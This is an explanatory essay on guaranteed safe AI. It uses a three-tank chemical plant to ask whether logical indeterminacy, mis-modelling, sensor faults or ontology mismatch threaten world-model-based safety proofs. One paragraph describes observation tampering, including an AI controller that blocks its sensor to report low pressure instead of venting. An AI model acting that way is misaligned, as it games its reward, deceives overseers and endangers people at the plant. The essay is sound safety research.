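# Is logical indeterminacy of interpretation the real obstacle for AI safety specifications that rely on world models?

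## What is a safety specification stated over a world model, and how could it be misread?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of research proposals for giving an AI system a mathematical guarantee about the effects of its behaviour. Regulators already demand rigorous evidence of safety for aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices, and the proposals would hold powerful AI systems to at least as strict a standard. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, gave the family its name and a common structure. They thought testing was too weak for the purpose, pointing out that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT and users still got around its precautions within a day of its release. A proof covers every case, provided that it proves the property people wanted.

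That proviso matters because proofs concern formal sentences, whose symbols somebody has to connect with pressures, pathogens or people. Theorems of logic show that a formal theory can be true under many different assignments of meaning to its symbols, and some have concluded that no formal specification can uniquely express what its authors mean. Others think the real dangers are more ordinary, such as a mistaken theory of the plant or a broken gauge.

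### The three parts

A guaranteed safe system has a *world model*, a *safety specification* and a *verifier*. The world model describes mathematically how the system's environment behaves and responds to the system's outputs. The safety specification states formally, in the world model's vocabulary, which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier proves or bounds how far the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

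A small chemical plant, for example, has three storage tanks, T1, T2 and T3, and an AI controller that reads a sensor on each tank once a second and then sets that tank's inlet and relief valves. The safety rule is that the pressure never exceeds 8 bar, roughly eight times atmospheric pressure. "Pressure" here could mean the physical pressure *p* that the steel has to withstand, the world model's variable *x*, which its designers mean to stand for *p*, or the reading *s* that the sensor sends to the controller. A subscript marks the tank, so *p*₂ is the physical pressure in T2. The formal specification mentions only *x*, and requires that *x* ≤ 8 for every tank at every second.

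Suppose an engineer required only that the controller close the inlet whenever *s* reaches 7.5 bar. This requirement relates inputs to outputs, so a verifier can check it by examining the controller alone. It leaves open whether closing the inlet keeps the pressure down. To establish that, the verifier needs premises about valves and gas, which the world model supplies. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that without a world model one can verify only relations between inputs and outputs, while people often want guarantees about the relation between inputs and outcomes. Some outcomes are also hard to observe, and one of their examples is how a group of wise humans would judge a result.

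Three premises are enough for the plant:

- In any one second, *x* rises by at most 0.2 bar.
- In any second with the inlet closed and the relief valve open, *x* falls.
- The reading *s* never differs from *x* by more than 0.1 bar.

Suppose the controller closes the inlet and opens the relief valve whenever *s* is 7.5 or more, and every tank starts at or below 7.8 bar. If *s* is below 7.5, then *x* is below 7.6 and will still be below 7.8 a second later. If *s* is 7.5 or more, *x* falls. In both cases, a tank at or below 7.8 bar stays there, so *x* never reaches 8. This proof is valid and does not contain the letter *p*.

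The general definition also evaluates a specification on a policy and a world model, without taking the physical plant as an input. In Dalrymple and colleagues' formal version, a policy π maps the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. A world model *m* takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. Each distribution represents chance with known odds, and the spread of the set represents ignorance of the odds themselves, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. A specification ψ gives every pair of policy and model a number ψ(π, *m*) between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the verifier's result lies in some permissible set. For the tanks, ψ(π, *m*) might be the probability that *x* stays at or below 8 in all three.

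Dalrymple and colleagues know this, and they offer a simple way to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a property proved relative to the model should hold in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of one in a million per second, that is about 92 per cent over a single day at the plant. They add that every strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world which could be false, and that a world model at least lets others inspect those beliefs. This is a fair reply to the complaint that models are fallible. It does less to address the worry about meaning, because estimating ε requires having already settled what the model describes, including that *x* refers to the pressure in these tanks.

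### What an interpretation is

An *interpretation* assigns an object to each name in a formal theory and a set or relation to each predicate, so that every sentence of the theory is either true or false. Suppose a theory contains the sentence "None of T1, T2 and T3 is Over", where "T1", "T2" and "T3" are names and "Over" is a predicate. On the intended interpretation, the names stand for three steel vessels, and "Over" stands for the set of vessels whose pressure exceeds 8 bar at some time. The sentence is then true exactly when the pressure in all three vessels always stays at or below 8 bar. On another interpretation, the names stand for the same vessels, but "Over" stands for the set of vessels made of glass. None of the three is glass, so the sentence is true whatever their pressure.

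Adding sentences to the theory helps exclude such interpretations. Once it links "Over" to *x*, and *x* to valves and readings, the glass interpretation no longer fits. But everything with the subscript 1 could still stand for the second vessel and its equipment, and everything with the subscript 2 for the first. The premises are the same for each tank, so if they were true before this swap, they are true after it. The swap doesn't affect a rule that covers all three tanks, but an instruction to vent T1 first would now vent the wrong vessel.

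An *unintended interpretation* makes every sentence of a theory true but is not the one its authors had in mind. *Logical indeterminacy* is the claim that nothing in a theory, however complete, singles out one interpretation as correct; the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument for it. The word "model" can be confusing here, because logicians use it for an interpretation that makes a theory true. The world model in guaranteed safe AI is instead a piece of theory, so it has interpretations of its own.

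### How a tank could burst all the same

If the verifier accepts the proof and T2 then bursts at 9 bar, at least one premise was false on the intended interpretation, because a valid argument cannot lead from true premises to a false conclusion. An engineer will look for the false premise. A logician may add that the same sentences could all be true of something else, such as a laboratory test rig with three small vessels and the same kinds of valve and sensor, where the pressure has never passed 8 bar. If the theory is about the rig, every sentence in it is true, the rule holds, the proof is correct, and the theory doesn't describe the tank that burst. This reading sounds perverse because everyone knows which vessels the engineers meant, but the theory doesn't include that knowledge, and any sentences added to state it would need an interpretation too.

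The engineer may find that residue has jammed the relief valve shut. In that case, *x* does not fall when the controller commands the valve to open, and the second premise is false of the plant. This is *mis-modelling*, a factual error in the world model or its assumptions that makes the model rule out something the world does. Nobody doubted what "relief valve" meant. Inspection or test commands could have exposed the fault, and a monitor that compares predictions with readings might have caught it in time to hand control to a backup.

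Such a monitor depends on *s*, which can be false. If *s*₂ stays at 6 bar while *p*₂ climbs to 9, the controller behaves exactly as the proof requires and the tank still fails. Formally this is a third false premise, but it deserves separate treatment because some agent may have an interest in the false reading. *Observation tampering* means changing what the sensors report without bringing about the state they are meant to indicate. An intruder could do this, and so could a controller whose training rewarded low readings, if blocking the sensor's line were easier than venting the tank. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have already defeated formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware. One remedy they discuss is a layer of simple sensors and processors with their own proofs and a protocol guaranteed to reveal tampering.

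So far the world model has had a variable for pressure because an engineer put one there. A model that a neural network learns from flow rates, temperatures and camera images may predict the plant very well using several hundred internal numbers, none of which is the pressure. The rule *x* ≤ 8 then has no *x* to apply to. This is an *ontology mismatch*, a difference between the variables in the machine's world model and the human concepts behind the specification. Engineers can train a second network to estimate pressure from the internal numbers and apply the rule to its output. But an estimate that agrees with *p* throughout the training data may differ from it in a fire, and the estimate would then satisfy the rule while the tank burst. Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of specification by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Their ranking includes something close to this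 approach, specifications with learned links between human concepts and physical states, which they place just above hand-written rules for narrow properties and below specifications whose every part a human has audited.

Pressure is also an easy example, because physicists agree on what it is and instrument makers know how to measure it. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would require a very detailed world model, since whether advice does harm can depend on remote facts about the person who takes it. "Harm" also has disputed borderline cases. A measurable proxy for harm may match human judgement well in normal conditions but stop matching it once a capable system optimises for the proxy.

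### What the dispute is about

Skeptics about the logical worry hold that it wrongly treats a specification as a text without context. Working specifications come with *grounding*, which is whatever connects a symbol to the thing it stands for, such as a sensor, a causal link, labelled examples or human use. On this view, the cable from T2 to the controller fixes what *x* refers to in a way no extra sentence could, and real failures come from wrong models or corrupted observations. According to the *relocation view*, grounding moves the indeterminacy of a specification to whatever does the grounding, rather than removing it. The cable carries a voltage that varies with the pressure in the tank, the strain on the sensor's membrane and the pressure in the short pipe between the tank and the sensor, and something has to settle which of these *x* is about.

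The disagreement affects where limited money and attention should go. If the skeptics are right, safety work on these systems should focus on checking models against the world, securing sensors and monitoring for surprises, and it can ignore the theorems of logic. If the relocation view is right and the leftover indeterminacy is dangerous, all of that work could succeed and the proof could still be about the wrong thing, so some effort would have to go into how a system's concepts acquire their content. The relocation view may also be true but harmless, as with the swapped tank labels. More theorem proving would not help in any of these cases. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that drew on a conference of more than 100 participants, separates verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right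 system?"), and a tank that bursts despite a valid proof is a failure of validation.

### Where the programmes stand in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed a programme called Safeguarded AI, which David Dalrymple launched and first directed, with £59m. Its teams are developing formal languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. ARIA's *Funded projects* page describes a certificate as an easy-to-check argument that "a controller composed with a world model satisfies its specification". The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under such guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through a verified gatekeeper.

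The plan changed twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview from November 2025, Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than the programme's designers expected. The agency therefore dropped a planned strand for specialised machine learning and expanded its toolkit beyond controlling cyber-physical systems (software that governs physical processes, such as the tank controller) to include verifying software and hardware. In 2026 it cancelled a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, which also announced that Nora Ammann would succeed Dalrymple as director. In the revised programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann confirmed that £18m had moved from machine learning to tools. She kept energy, transport and medical devices as later targets, with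 the programme due to finish at the end of 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page has a rolling call for teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions".

A specification's symbols are easier to connect to physical things in verified software than in a chemical plant, because chip designers build memory cells to behave as the programmer's symbols require, while nobody designed the gas in T2 to obey the equations for *x*. What the symbols stand for will matter more if the tools are used for power grids and hospitals. Either way, Ammann expects trust to depend more on the specifications and the assumptions around them as proofs become easier to produce. The programme is funding ways to help people audit both, as well as run-time checks of incoming observations against the model.

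LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is Bengio, is working on a predictor that estimates the probability of specific harms, with a guardrail that withholds outputs when the estimate is too high. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. This guarantee is also relative to a description of the world, because the paper assesses danger by the probabilities that the training data and prior assumptions support, which may differ from the true ones. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that depends on assumptions and does not cover one-off honest mistakes.

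## What do the logical theorems show about a specification?

A guarantee of this kind is a proof from formal premises, so theorems about formal theories apply to it. People who argue that a specification cannot fix its own meaning usually appeal to two results, and often conflate them. The Löwenheim–Skolem theorems concern how many objects a theory could be about, while the much simpler permutation argument concerns which objects they are. A rule about three tanks does not meet the conditions of the Löwenheim–Skolem theorems, but the permutation argument applies to it fully.

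### Theories about infinitely many things

The Löwenheim–Skolem theorems hold for *first-order* theories, in which "every" and "some" range over individual objects and never over collections of objects. "Every tank is vented" is first-order, while "every non-empty collection of readings has a lowest member" is not. The theory's vocabulary must be countable, meaning that one could list its symbols as a first, a second, a third and so on. The theory must also be true under some interpretation with infinitely many objects. Any theory that an engineer could write down has a countable vocabulary, so in practice infinity is the condition that matters. Given such an interpretation:

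- By the downward theorem, some countable part of it makes exactly the same first-order sentences true.
- By the upward theorem, it has extensions of every larger infinite size, and these too make exactly the same first-order sentences true.

Infinite collections come in different sizes. Georg Cantor showed this in the nineteenth century by proving that even an endless list cannot include all the real numbers. Together, the two theorems imply that the theory has an interpretation of every infinite size. Button and Walsh (2015), in *Structure and Categoricity*, draw the usual conclusion that no such theory is *categorical*. A theory is categorical if all its interpretations are *isomorphic*, meaning that they have the same structure and differ at most in which objects occupy it. Interpretations of different sizes cannot have the same structure.

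The world model of the chemical plant treats the pressure *x* as a real number, so it has infinitely many objects and the theorems apply. We can build a countable interpretation by starting with a few numbers, such as 8 and 0.2. Whenever some number stands in a given relation to the numbers already collected, we add one that does. For instance, if 2 is in the collection, we add a number whose square is 2. Even repeated without end, this procedure yields only a countable collection, yet the same first-order sentences are true of it as of all the real numbers. If the vocabulary covers just addition, multiplication and order, the real solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients form such a collection. It includes the square root of 2 but not π, so no pressure equals π bar under this interpretation.

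An engineer can ignore this, partly because the sensors are too coarse to detect the difference, but also because the new interpretation agrees with the intended one on every first-order sentence, including the safety rule. If *x* ≤ 8 for every tank at every second on the intended interpretation, the same holds on all the larger and smaller ones that the theorems supply. The theorems caused more trouble in the foundations of mathematics, where they imply that set theory has a countable interpretation (if it has any), even though one can prove in set theory that uncountable collections exist. An interpretation would be a worry for a safety specification only if it disagreed with the intended one about some sentence, or agreed about every sentence but was about the wrong objects.

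### Relabelling the tanks

The permutation argument produces interpretations about the wrong objects. Button and Walsh present its mathematical core as the Push-Through Construction. The construction starts with any interpretation and any one-to-one function π from its objects onto a collection of objects. If a name stood for *a*, it now stands for π(*a*). If a relation held between *a* and *b*, it now holds between π(*a*) and π(*b*), and functions change in the same way. The pattern of names and relations stays the same, so exactly the same sentences are true. When π only rearranges the original objects, it is a permutation, the case on which Hilary Putnam concentrated.

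Suppose tank T1 is at 7.7 bar with its relief valve open, and tanks T2 and T3 are at 3 and 4 bar with their valves shut. A tank counts as high at 7.5 bar or above, and the rule is "every high tank is vented". On the intended interpretation, the predicates High and Vented each apply only to T1, written High = {T1} and Vented = {T1}. Let π send T1 to T2, T2 to T3 and T3 to T1.

| | Intended | Everything relabelled | Only "High" changed |
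|---|---|---|---|
| The name "T1" | first vessel | second vessel | first vessel |
| High | {T1} | {T2} | {T2} |
| Vented | {T1} | {T2} | {T1} |
| "T1 is high" | true | true | false |
| "Every high tank is vented" | true | true | false |

After the relabelling, "High" applies to a tank at 3 bar and every sentence keeps its truth value. Adding a sentence about pressure to the theory would not reveal the change, because π would also reinterpret the symbol for "the pressure of", and the reinterpreted function would assign 7.7 to the second vessel. The objection that the second vessel is really at 3 bar uses "pressure" in its ordinary sense, which is not part of the theory.

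The earlier swap of tank labels worked without changing the meaning of "pressure" because the same premises applied to each tank. A permutation works however much the tanks differ, because it reinterprets the predicates along with the names.

Relabelling still works when the plant changes over time. If T3 becomes high an hour later, the relabelled "High" applies to the first vessel from then on, and the rule about venting stays true at every second. The method also works for histories that never happen. Putnam (1981) described deviant meanings for "cat" and "mat" under which the sentence "a cat is on a mat" keeps its truth value in every possible situation, although in some situations "cat" stands for cherries. A world model that covers all possible runs of the plant is therefore as open to relabelling as a description of one moment.

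The last column of the table shows the limit of the argument. If only "High" is reinterpreted, T2 is high and not vented, so the rule is false. Reinterpretations therefore have to be coordinated, and the theory restricts them. "High" and "Vented" can each refer to any of eight sets of tanks, which gives 64 combinations, and the rule is true under 27 of them. Adding the sentences "exactly one tank is high" and "exactly one tank is vented" leaves only three combinations: High and Vented are both {T1}, both {T2} or both {T3}. Extra sentences can exclude many combinations, but they cannot single out one of these three, because the three are relabellings of one another.

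Something outside the theory could determine the interpretation. If "Vented" must stand for the vessels whose valves are actually open, only High = {T1} makes all three sentences true. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen uses a similar example in *Putnam's Paradox*, with a language whose only non-logical word is "water". For each number *N*, the theory contains the sentences "At least *N* things are water" and "At least *N* things are not water". The theory is consistent, but if the world contains only finitely many water molecules, and every sample of water is a finite collection of them, it is false on any interpretation under which "water" denotes water.

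### Putnam's two premises

Putnam's target was a view he called metaphysical realism, according to which even an ideal theory, one that passed every test people could conceive of, might still be false of the world. The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta gives Putnam's argument two premises:

1. Any consistent theory is true under some correspondence between its words and things in the world.
2. No such correspondence is privileged over the others.

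If both hold, a consistent theory cannot be plainly false, because a correspondence that makes it false is no more correct than one that makes it true. This would have the strange consequence that no explosion at the plant could show that the premises about valves and gas were mistaken, as long as they did not contradict one another.

It is a theorem that any consistent theory is true under some correspondence with the world, given three conditions listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Completeness Theorem*. The theory must be first-order, the world must be infinite, and the theory must imply that the world is infinite. By Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem of 1930, a consistent first-order theory has some interpretation, though its objects may all be numbers. The upward Löwenheim–Skolem theorem then provides an interpretation with as many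 objects as the world contains, and those objects can be replaced one for one with things in the world. A theory with a finite interpretation doesn't need the Löwenheim–Skolem step, as long as the world contains enough things. For example, a theory of three tanks can be true of any three objects if one sorts them suitably into "High" and "Vented".

The tank proof illustrates the theorem. Suppose the relief valve on T2 jams and the pressure climbs to 9 bar, with the sensor reporting it correctly throughout. The three premises are still consistent, and both the test rig and a simulated run in which the valve works would make them all true.

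But suppose *s* must stand for the readings the sensor actually sent, and the numerals keep their usual meanings. Because the third premise keeps *s* within 0.1 bar of *x*, a reading of 9 then puts *x* at 8.9 or more, and the theory is false however else one interprets *x*. Putnam would not have disputed this, because his argument concerns a theory that agrees with every observation, and this one conflicts with a sensor reading. The theorem still allows an ordinary theory to be wrong once some of its words have fixed meanings.

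The other premise, that no correspondence is privileged, is a philosophical claim. Logicians define truth under an interpretation without mentioning sensors, causes or intentions, but these might still favour one interpretation over another. David Lewis, among others, rejected the premise, and Putnam replied that any constraint his critics proposed would be just more theory to reinterpret.

The premise is more plausible for some words than for others. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nonstandard Models* notes that people have scratched Fido behind the ears, and that this causal connection helps explain why the name "Fido" refers to that dog. Button and Walsh similarly say that a causal link makes it at least plausible that "cat" picks out cats, but that it is much less obvious what could tie "27" to one abstract object. The rule *x* ≤ 8 contains both kinds of symbol, since engineers can run a cable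 to T2 but not to the number 8.

### Finite specifications

A digital controller works with a finite set of pressure values, even though physicists describe pressure with real numbers. If each sensor reports from 0 to 10 bar in steps of 0.1, it has 101 possible readings, and the three sensors together have 1,030,301 possible combinations. A specification about these combinations concerns a finite structure, and every finite structure with a finite vocabulary has a first-order sentence that describes it completely, up to isomorphism.

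The sentence lists everything there is. For the tanks, it would be "There are objects *a*, *b* and *c*, all different, and everything is one of them; *a* is high and vented; *b* and *c* are neither high nor vented." Any interpretation that makes this true has exactly three objects with these properties. Larger finite structures need longer sentences, but each sentence is still finite because there are finitely many objects and predicates to list. The sentence needs an equality symbol to rule out a fourth object that duplicates *b* in every respect. *Succinct Definitions in the First Order Theory of Graphs* gives the result for graphs, which are networks of points and links: every finite graph has a defining sentence of this kind, and no infinite graph does. Infinite graphs lack one because of the upward Löwenheim–Skolem theorem.

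Löwenheim–Skolem is therefore the wrong theorem to cite against a specification of this finite kind. The description does have many interpretations, but they all come from relabelling. If the three vessels are the only objects, there are three ways to make the sentence about *a*, *b* and *c* true, or six if the theory also includes the names "T1", "T2" and "T3". A different set of three objects would give the same number again.

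### Deadlines and "eventually"

A specification can cover infinitely many moments even when the machine is finite. If the plant's seconds are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on without end, a rule about what happens "always" or "eventually" quantifies over all the natural numbers. Peano arithmetic, the standard first-order theory of these numbers, has one induction axiom for each formula. According to this axiom, if the formula is true of 0, and is true of n + 1 whenever it is true of n, then it is true of every number.

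Peano arithmetic has unintended interpretations that contain all the ordinary numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), followed by *nonstandard numbers* greater than all of them. In such an interpretation, no formula is true of exactly the ordinary numbers. Such a formula would be true of 0 and, whenever it was true of a number, true of the next one, so by the induction axiom for that formula it would be true of everything, including the nonstandard numbers. Smith (2011) gives this proof in *Tennenbaum's Theorem*, and logicians call the result overspill.

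These interpretations can disagree with the intended one about whether a program stops, as Eliezer Yudkowsky explains in his dialogue *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers*. A program that runs forever doesn't stop at any ordinary second, but under some interpretation of the axioms it may stop at a nonstandard second, which no clock would ever reach. For example, a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic will run forever if the axioms are consistent. But in that case, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, nobody can prove from those axioms that it runs forever. Adding the false axiom "this program eventually halts" would therefore not create a contradiction, so a consistency check is not enough to show that something will eventually happen.

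A program that really halts causes no such problem. If it halts at second 97, one can prove this by following it for 97 steps, and every interpretation of the axioms contains the number 97. Smith states the general fact for sentences whose quantifiers all have explicit bounds, such as "at some second before 100". If such a sentence is true of the ordinary numbers, it is true under every interpretation of Peano arithmetic. The same applies to its negation, so the interpretations never disagree about it.

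Suppose the plant's description gives pressure in whole tenths of a bar, so that arithmetic can express it. Nonstandard numbers then don't affect the rule "*x* ≤ 8 at every second up to 86,400", which covers one day, or the rule "the purge finishes within 60 seconds". Engineers have a better reason to prefer deadlines than avoiding this logical problem, since a rule that the purge finishes "eventually" would allow it to take a thousand years.

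Unbounded rules can also be safe if there is a proof. The tank proof set no time limit. It showed that a tank at or below 7.8 bar stays there from one second to the next, and an induction axiom extends this to every second, including nonstandard ones. Problems arise when an unbounded claim is true of the ordinary numbers but the axioms are too weak to prove it.

A stronger logic, *second-order* logic, can exclude the nonstandard numbers. It can quantify over collections, and so require induction for every collection of numbers, whether or not a formula defines it. The ordinary numbers form one of these collections, and induction on it rules out any other numbers. Richard Dedekind proved that the resulting theory is categorical. *The recognizability of sets of graphs is a robust property* notes that a single formula with quantifiers over sets is enough to characterize the order of the numbers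 alone.

However, Button and Walsh explain that Dedekind's theorem assumes "every collection" really means every collection. Under Leon Henkin's more permissive reading, the quantifiers may range over fewer collections, and then the Löwenheim–Skolem theorems apply again. A sceptic can ask what makes the fuller reading the right one. Even if the fuller reading is right, Dedekind's theorem fixes the interpretation only up to isomorphism, and relabelling the numbers turns one interpretation into another isomorphic one.

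Stanley Tennenbaum's theorem offers another way to rule out nonstandard numbers. If a countable interpretation of Peano arithmetic contains them, no algorithm can carry out its addition. So if "+" stands for something a computer can do, the numbers must be the ordinary ones. Smith is unconvinced, because people only work out sums for tractably small numbers, and that finite practice is compatible with more than one continuation. This hardly matters for the plant, because twenty years of operation come to about 630 million seconds, and the interpretations agree when time is bounded by a number of that size.

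### What unintended interpretations do to a proof

The rules of first-order proof are *sound*. If one can prove φ from the premises Γ, written Γ ⊢ φ in *Blurred Drinker Paradoxes and Blurred Choice Axioms* (2026), then φ is true under every interpretation that makes all of Γ true. An unintended interpretation, by definition, makes all the premises true, so it makes the conclusion true as well.

If a single interpretation makes the premises true and the desired conclusion false, the conclusion does not follow from the premises and nobody can prove it from them. This happens in ordinary software verification, where *Complete first-order reasoning for functional programs* (Murali, Peña and colleagues, 2026) calls such interpretations "rogue". One of its examples defines a property R of lists of numbers. A list with one entry has R if the entry is 1. A longer list has R if its first two entries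 are equal and the list without its first entry also has R. Every finite list with R must then begin with 1, because all its entries equal the last one, which is 1. But the axioms for lists also permit an object that behaves like an endless list of 2s. This object satisfies the definition of R at each step, because it has no last entry that would have to be 1.

Murali and colleagues studied the method behind two practical verifiers, Liquid Haskell and Leon, which repeatedly replace a function by its definition and pass the result to an automatic solver. They proved that, within a broad class of claims, the method can establish exactly those that hold under every interpretation satisfying the combined axioms. So if it fails on a claim in this class that is true of ordinary finite lists, the claim must be false under some other interpretation that satisfies the axioms. Users can exclude that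 interpretation by supplying a lemma that they prove by induction. Requiring every list to have a length would not work, because the length could be a nonstandard number.

*An Infinite Needle in a Finite Haystack* (Elad, Padon and Shoham, 2023) describes the same difficulty in proofs about distributed systems. In its simplest example, a machine echoes a value in its starting round and may repeat an earlier value in later rounds, so all the values it echoes should be identical. The proof uses the premise that any value echoed after the starting round was also echoed in some earlier round. With finitely many rounds, one can trace each echo back to the start. But the first-order axioms for the order of rounds allow an endless descending chain, in which every echo of the value B has an earlier echo of B and none occurs in the starting round. The machine could then echo a different value, A, in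 the starting round, and the proof fails. A similar chain blocks a proof about Paxos, a protocol by which networked computers agree on a value. On problems of this sort, leading solvers ran without producing an answer or returned "unknown". Elad and colleagues built a tool that found the unintended infinite interpretation in all 21 of their test cases, so users could see which axiom to add.

In these cases the unintended interpretation makes more work for the engineers, but the error is on the safe side because the verifier rejects a true claim. A relabelling of the tanks, by contrast, makes exactly the same sentences true as the intended interpretation, so it never blocks a proof, no failed proof will reveal it, and no lemma will remove it. The sentence "every high tank is vented" remains proved under both interpretations, which differ only in which vessels the sentence is about.

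## How do the symbols in a working specification get connected to the world?

Adding more sentences could not rule out a relabelling of the tanks, but the people who build and run a plant also have drawings, cables and test gauges, and they can consult each other. On the skeptics' view, these resources connect each symbol to a particular tank, and somebody can inspect most of those connections.

### From the predicate "High" to the steel

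The specification defines a tank as High when its variable *x* is at least 7.5, so in the sentence "T2 is High", the first link leads from the predicate to the model variable *x*₂. This link holds by stipulation, and a program or anyone who can read the file can check it.

The next link, from *x*₂ to the vessel, is an *abstraction relation*, a mapping that determines which physical states count as which states of the world model. T2 contains an enormous number of gas molecules, but the model represents them with a single number. The designers decide that every arrangement of gas that presses on the wall at 7.6 bar counts as *x*₂ = 7.6. A process engineer can check this link with a drawing and a trusted gauge, but a program can't check it by reading files, because one end of it is a steel vessel.

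The controller uses a separate route that begins at the vessel. Gas bends a membrane in the sensor, which changes a voltage carried by a cable. Physics and wiring fix this link, and a technician can check it by applying a known pressure to the sensor. An *estimator*, the software that turns measurements into values for the model's variables, multiplies the voltage by a calibration constant to produce the reading *s*₂. If the sensor gives half a volt per bar, 3.75 volts becomes 7.5 bar. A programmer can prove that the code multiplies correctly, but checking the constant requires the technician's test.

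T2 is therefore connected to the symbols in two ways. The designers' relation connects *p*₂ to *x*₂, and the hardware connects *p*₂ to *s*₂. The third premise of the tank proof, that *s* never differs from *x* by more than 0.1 bar, requires these two connections to agree. A technician can test this by raising T2 to 7.5 bar on a reference gauge and checking *s*₂. If an electrician had swapped T2's cable with another tank's, the reading for that other tank would change instead.

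### Sound abstraction

Calibration compares the model with the plant at one moment, but a proof also relies on what the model predicts for the next moment. Dalrymple and colleagues define a *sound abstraction* to capture what a trustworthy prediction requires. Let *X* be the set of physical states and let *f* give, for each of them, the probabilities of the next state. In symbols, *f*: *X* → Δ*X*, where Δ*X* is the set of probability distributions over *X*. The model has its own states *A* and its own dynamics *g*: *A* → Δ*A*. The abstraction relation *a*: *X* → P(*A*) gives, for each physical state, the set of model states that describe it. The model is a sound abstraction if

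*f* ∘ *a* ⪯ *a* ∘ *g*,

where the function on the left of each ∘ acts first. On the left-hand side, the plant takes a step and someone describes the result. On the right-hand side, someone describes the plant and the model takes the step. The condition is that the right-hand side covers everything on the left. The model may allow events that never happen, which makes it pessimistic, but the plant must never do anything that the model excludes.

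Suppose the pressure in T2 is 7.5 bar with the inlet open, and a second later it is 7.64. The model allows any value up to 7.7, so this step satisfies the condition. The controller then closes the inlet and commands the relief valve to open, but the valve jams while the inlet leaks, and the pressure reaches 7.75. The model allows only values below 7.64, so this step fails the condition, and mis-modelling is this kind of failure.

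If the condition holds at every step and the model never reaches a state above 8 bar, the plant never reaches a state that *a* describes as above 8 bar. This protects the tank only if *a* describes every dangerous state as dangerous, and the inequality doesn't ensure that. A perverse designer could choose a relation that describes T2 as holding a steady 3 bar with the inlet open, whatever its actual condition. The model allows a tank to stay at 3 bar, so the inequality would hold even while T2 burst. Soundness is a test of the model's dynamics against a given relation, so somebody has to choose a sensible relation first. Whether anything fixes that choice uniquely is a further question.

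Dalrymple and colleagues imagine world models whose soundness people could prove from the laws of physics. But they point out that physics alone would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that no physical law implies. Engineers usually have to estimate soundness from data. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, call an abstraction statistically sound if it includes the system's true distribution of behaviour with probability at least 1 − α over the runs its builders sampled. For a new environment, their method has an operator collect fresh runs and compute the probability that the system's behaviour still falls within the abstraction. In their two case studies, a waypoint-following task and a simulated car on a hill, this check reliably distinguished familiar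 conditions from altered ones.

### Predicates that a network supplies

Pressure can be defined by a unit and read from a gauge, but a rule that no relief valve may open while a person stands near the vent needs the predicate "Person", which no engineer can define in terms of pixels. This rule needs the learned links between concepts and physical states that Dalrymple and colleagues place at Level 4 of their ranking. At the top level, such a specification is a logical formula, and neural networks supply some of its predicates. At the plant, a network would take a camera image and return a yes-or-no answer or a probability, which the formula would use as the truth value of "a person is near the vent".

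Labelled images and a training procedure fix this link. Nobody can check it by reading, as they could the definition of "High", because the network's weights aren't a definition that a person could follow. An inspector can compare the network's outputs with new labels, which gives evidence about images similar to those in the sample. Engineers can sometimes leave such a predicate out of the safety rule. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, where one can formalise safety for the whole vehicle without formalising what it means for the object detector to be correct. The detector then matters only through its effect on where the car goes.

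### Designations

Software engineers had worked on the same problem decades earlier. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson published "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" in 1997, and Zave sums up its message about requirements by calling the environment "the only thing" that matters. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, sets out the scheme as

*E*, *S* ⊢ *R*.

*R* is the requirement, a condition the customer wants to hold in the environment. *E* is domain knowledge, the facts about the environment that hold whatever the machine does. *S* is a rule for the machine that mentions only events and states the machine shares with its environment, such as a sensor signal or the switching of a motor. Anyone should be able to deduce *R* from *E* and *S* without knowing anything more about the environment. Jackson calls *S* the specification, but a *safety* specification in guaranteed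 safe AI corresponds to *R*, and the world model supplies *E*.

Jackson's example is a lift that has to stop at a floor. The machine has no direct access to the car's position, but a sensor switches on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. If the machine stops the motor when the sensor switches on, the car will therefore stop a quarter of an inch below the floor. The tank proof has the same structure, with its three premises as *E* and the rule about closing the inlet at 7.5 bar as *S*.

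The deduction still doesn't connect the word "floor" to a building. For this Jackson uses a *designation*, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page based on the "Four Dark Corners" paper, defines as an informal description of what a basic formal term means. One of Jackson's designations is:

Mother(*x*, *y*) ≅ *x* is the genetic mother of *y*.

The left side is a formal predicate, and the right side is a rule in English for recognising when it applies. The word "genetic" is there because "mother" alone might include stepmothers, and "natural mother" would be unclear in cases of surrogacy. Jackson holds that the right side is necessarily informal. If it were a formula, it would be a *definition*, which only abbreviates, and the terms in the formula would need designations of their own. One can define "uncle" and "niece" from "male", "female" and "parent", but no further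 definition will connect "parent" to people.

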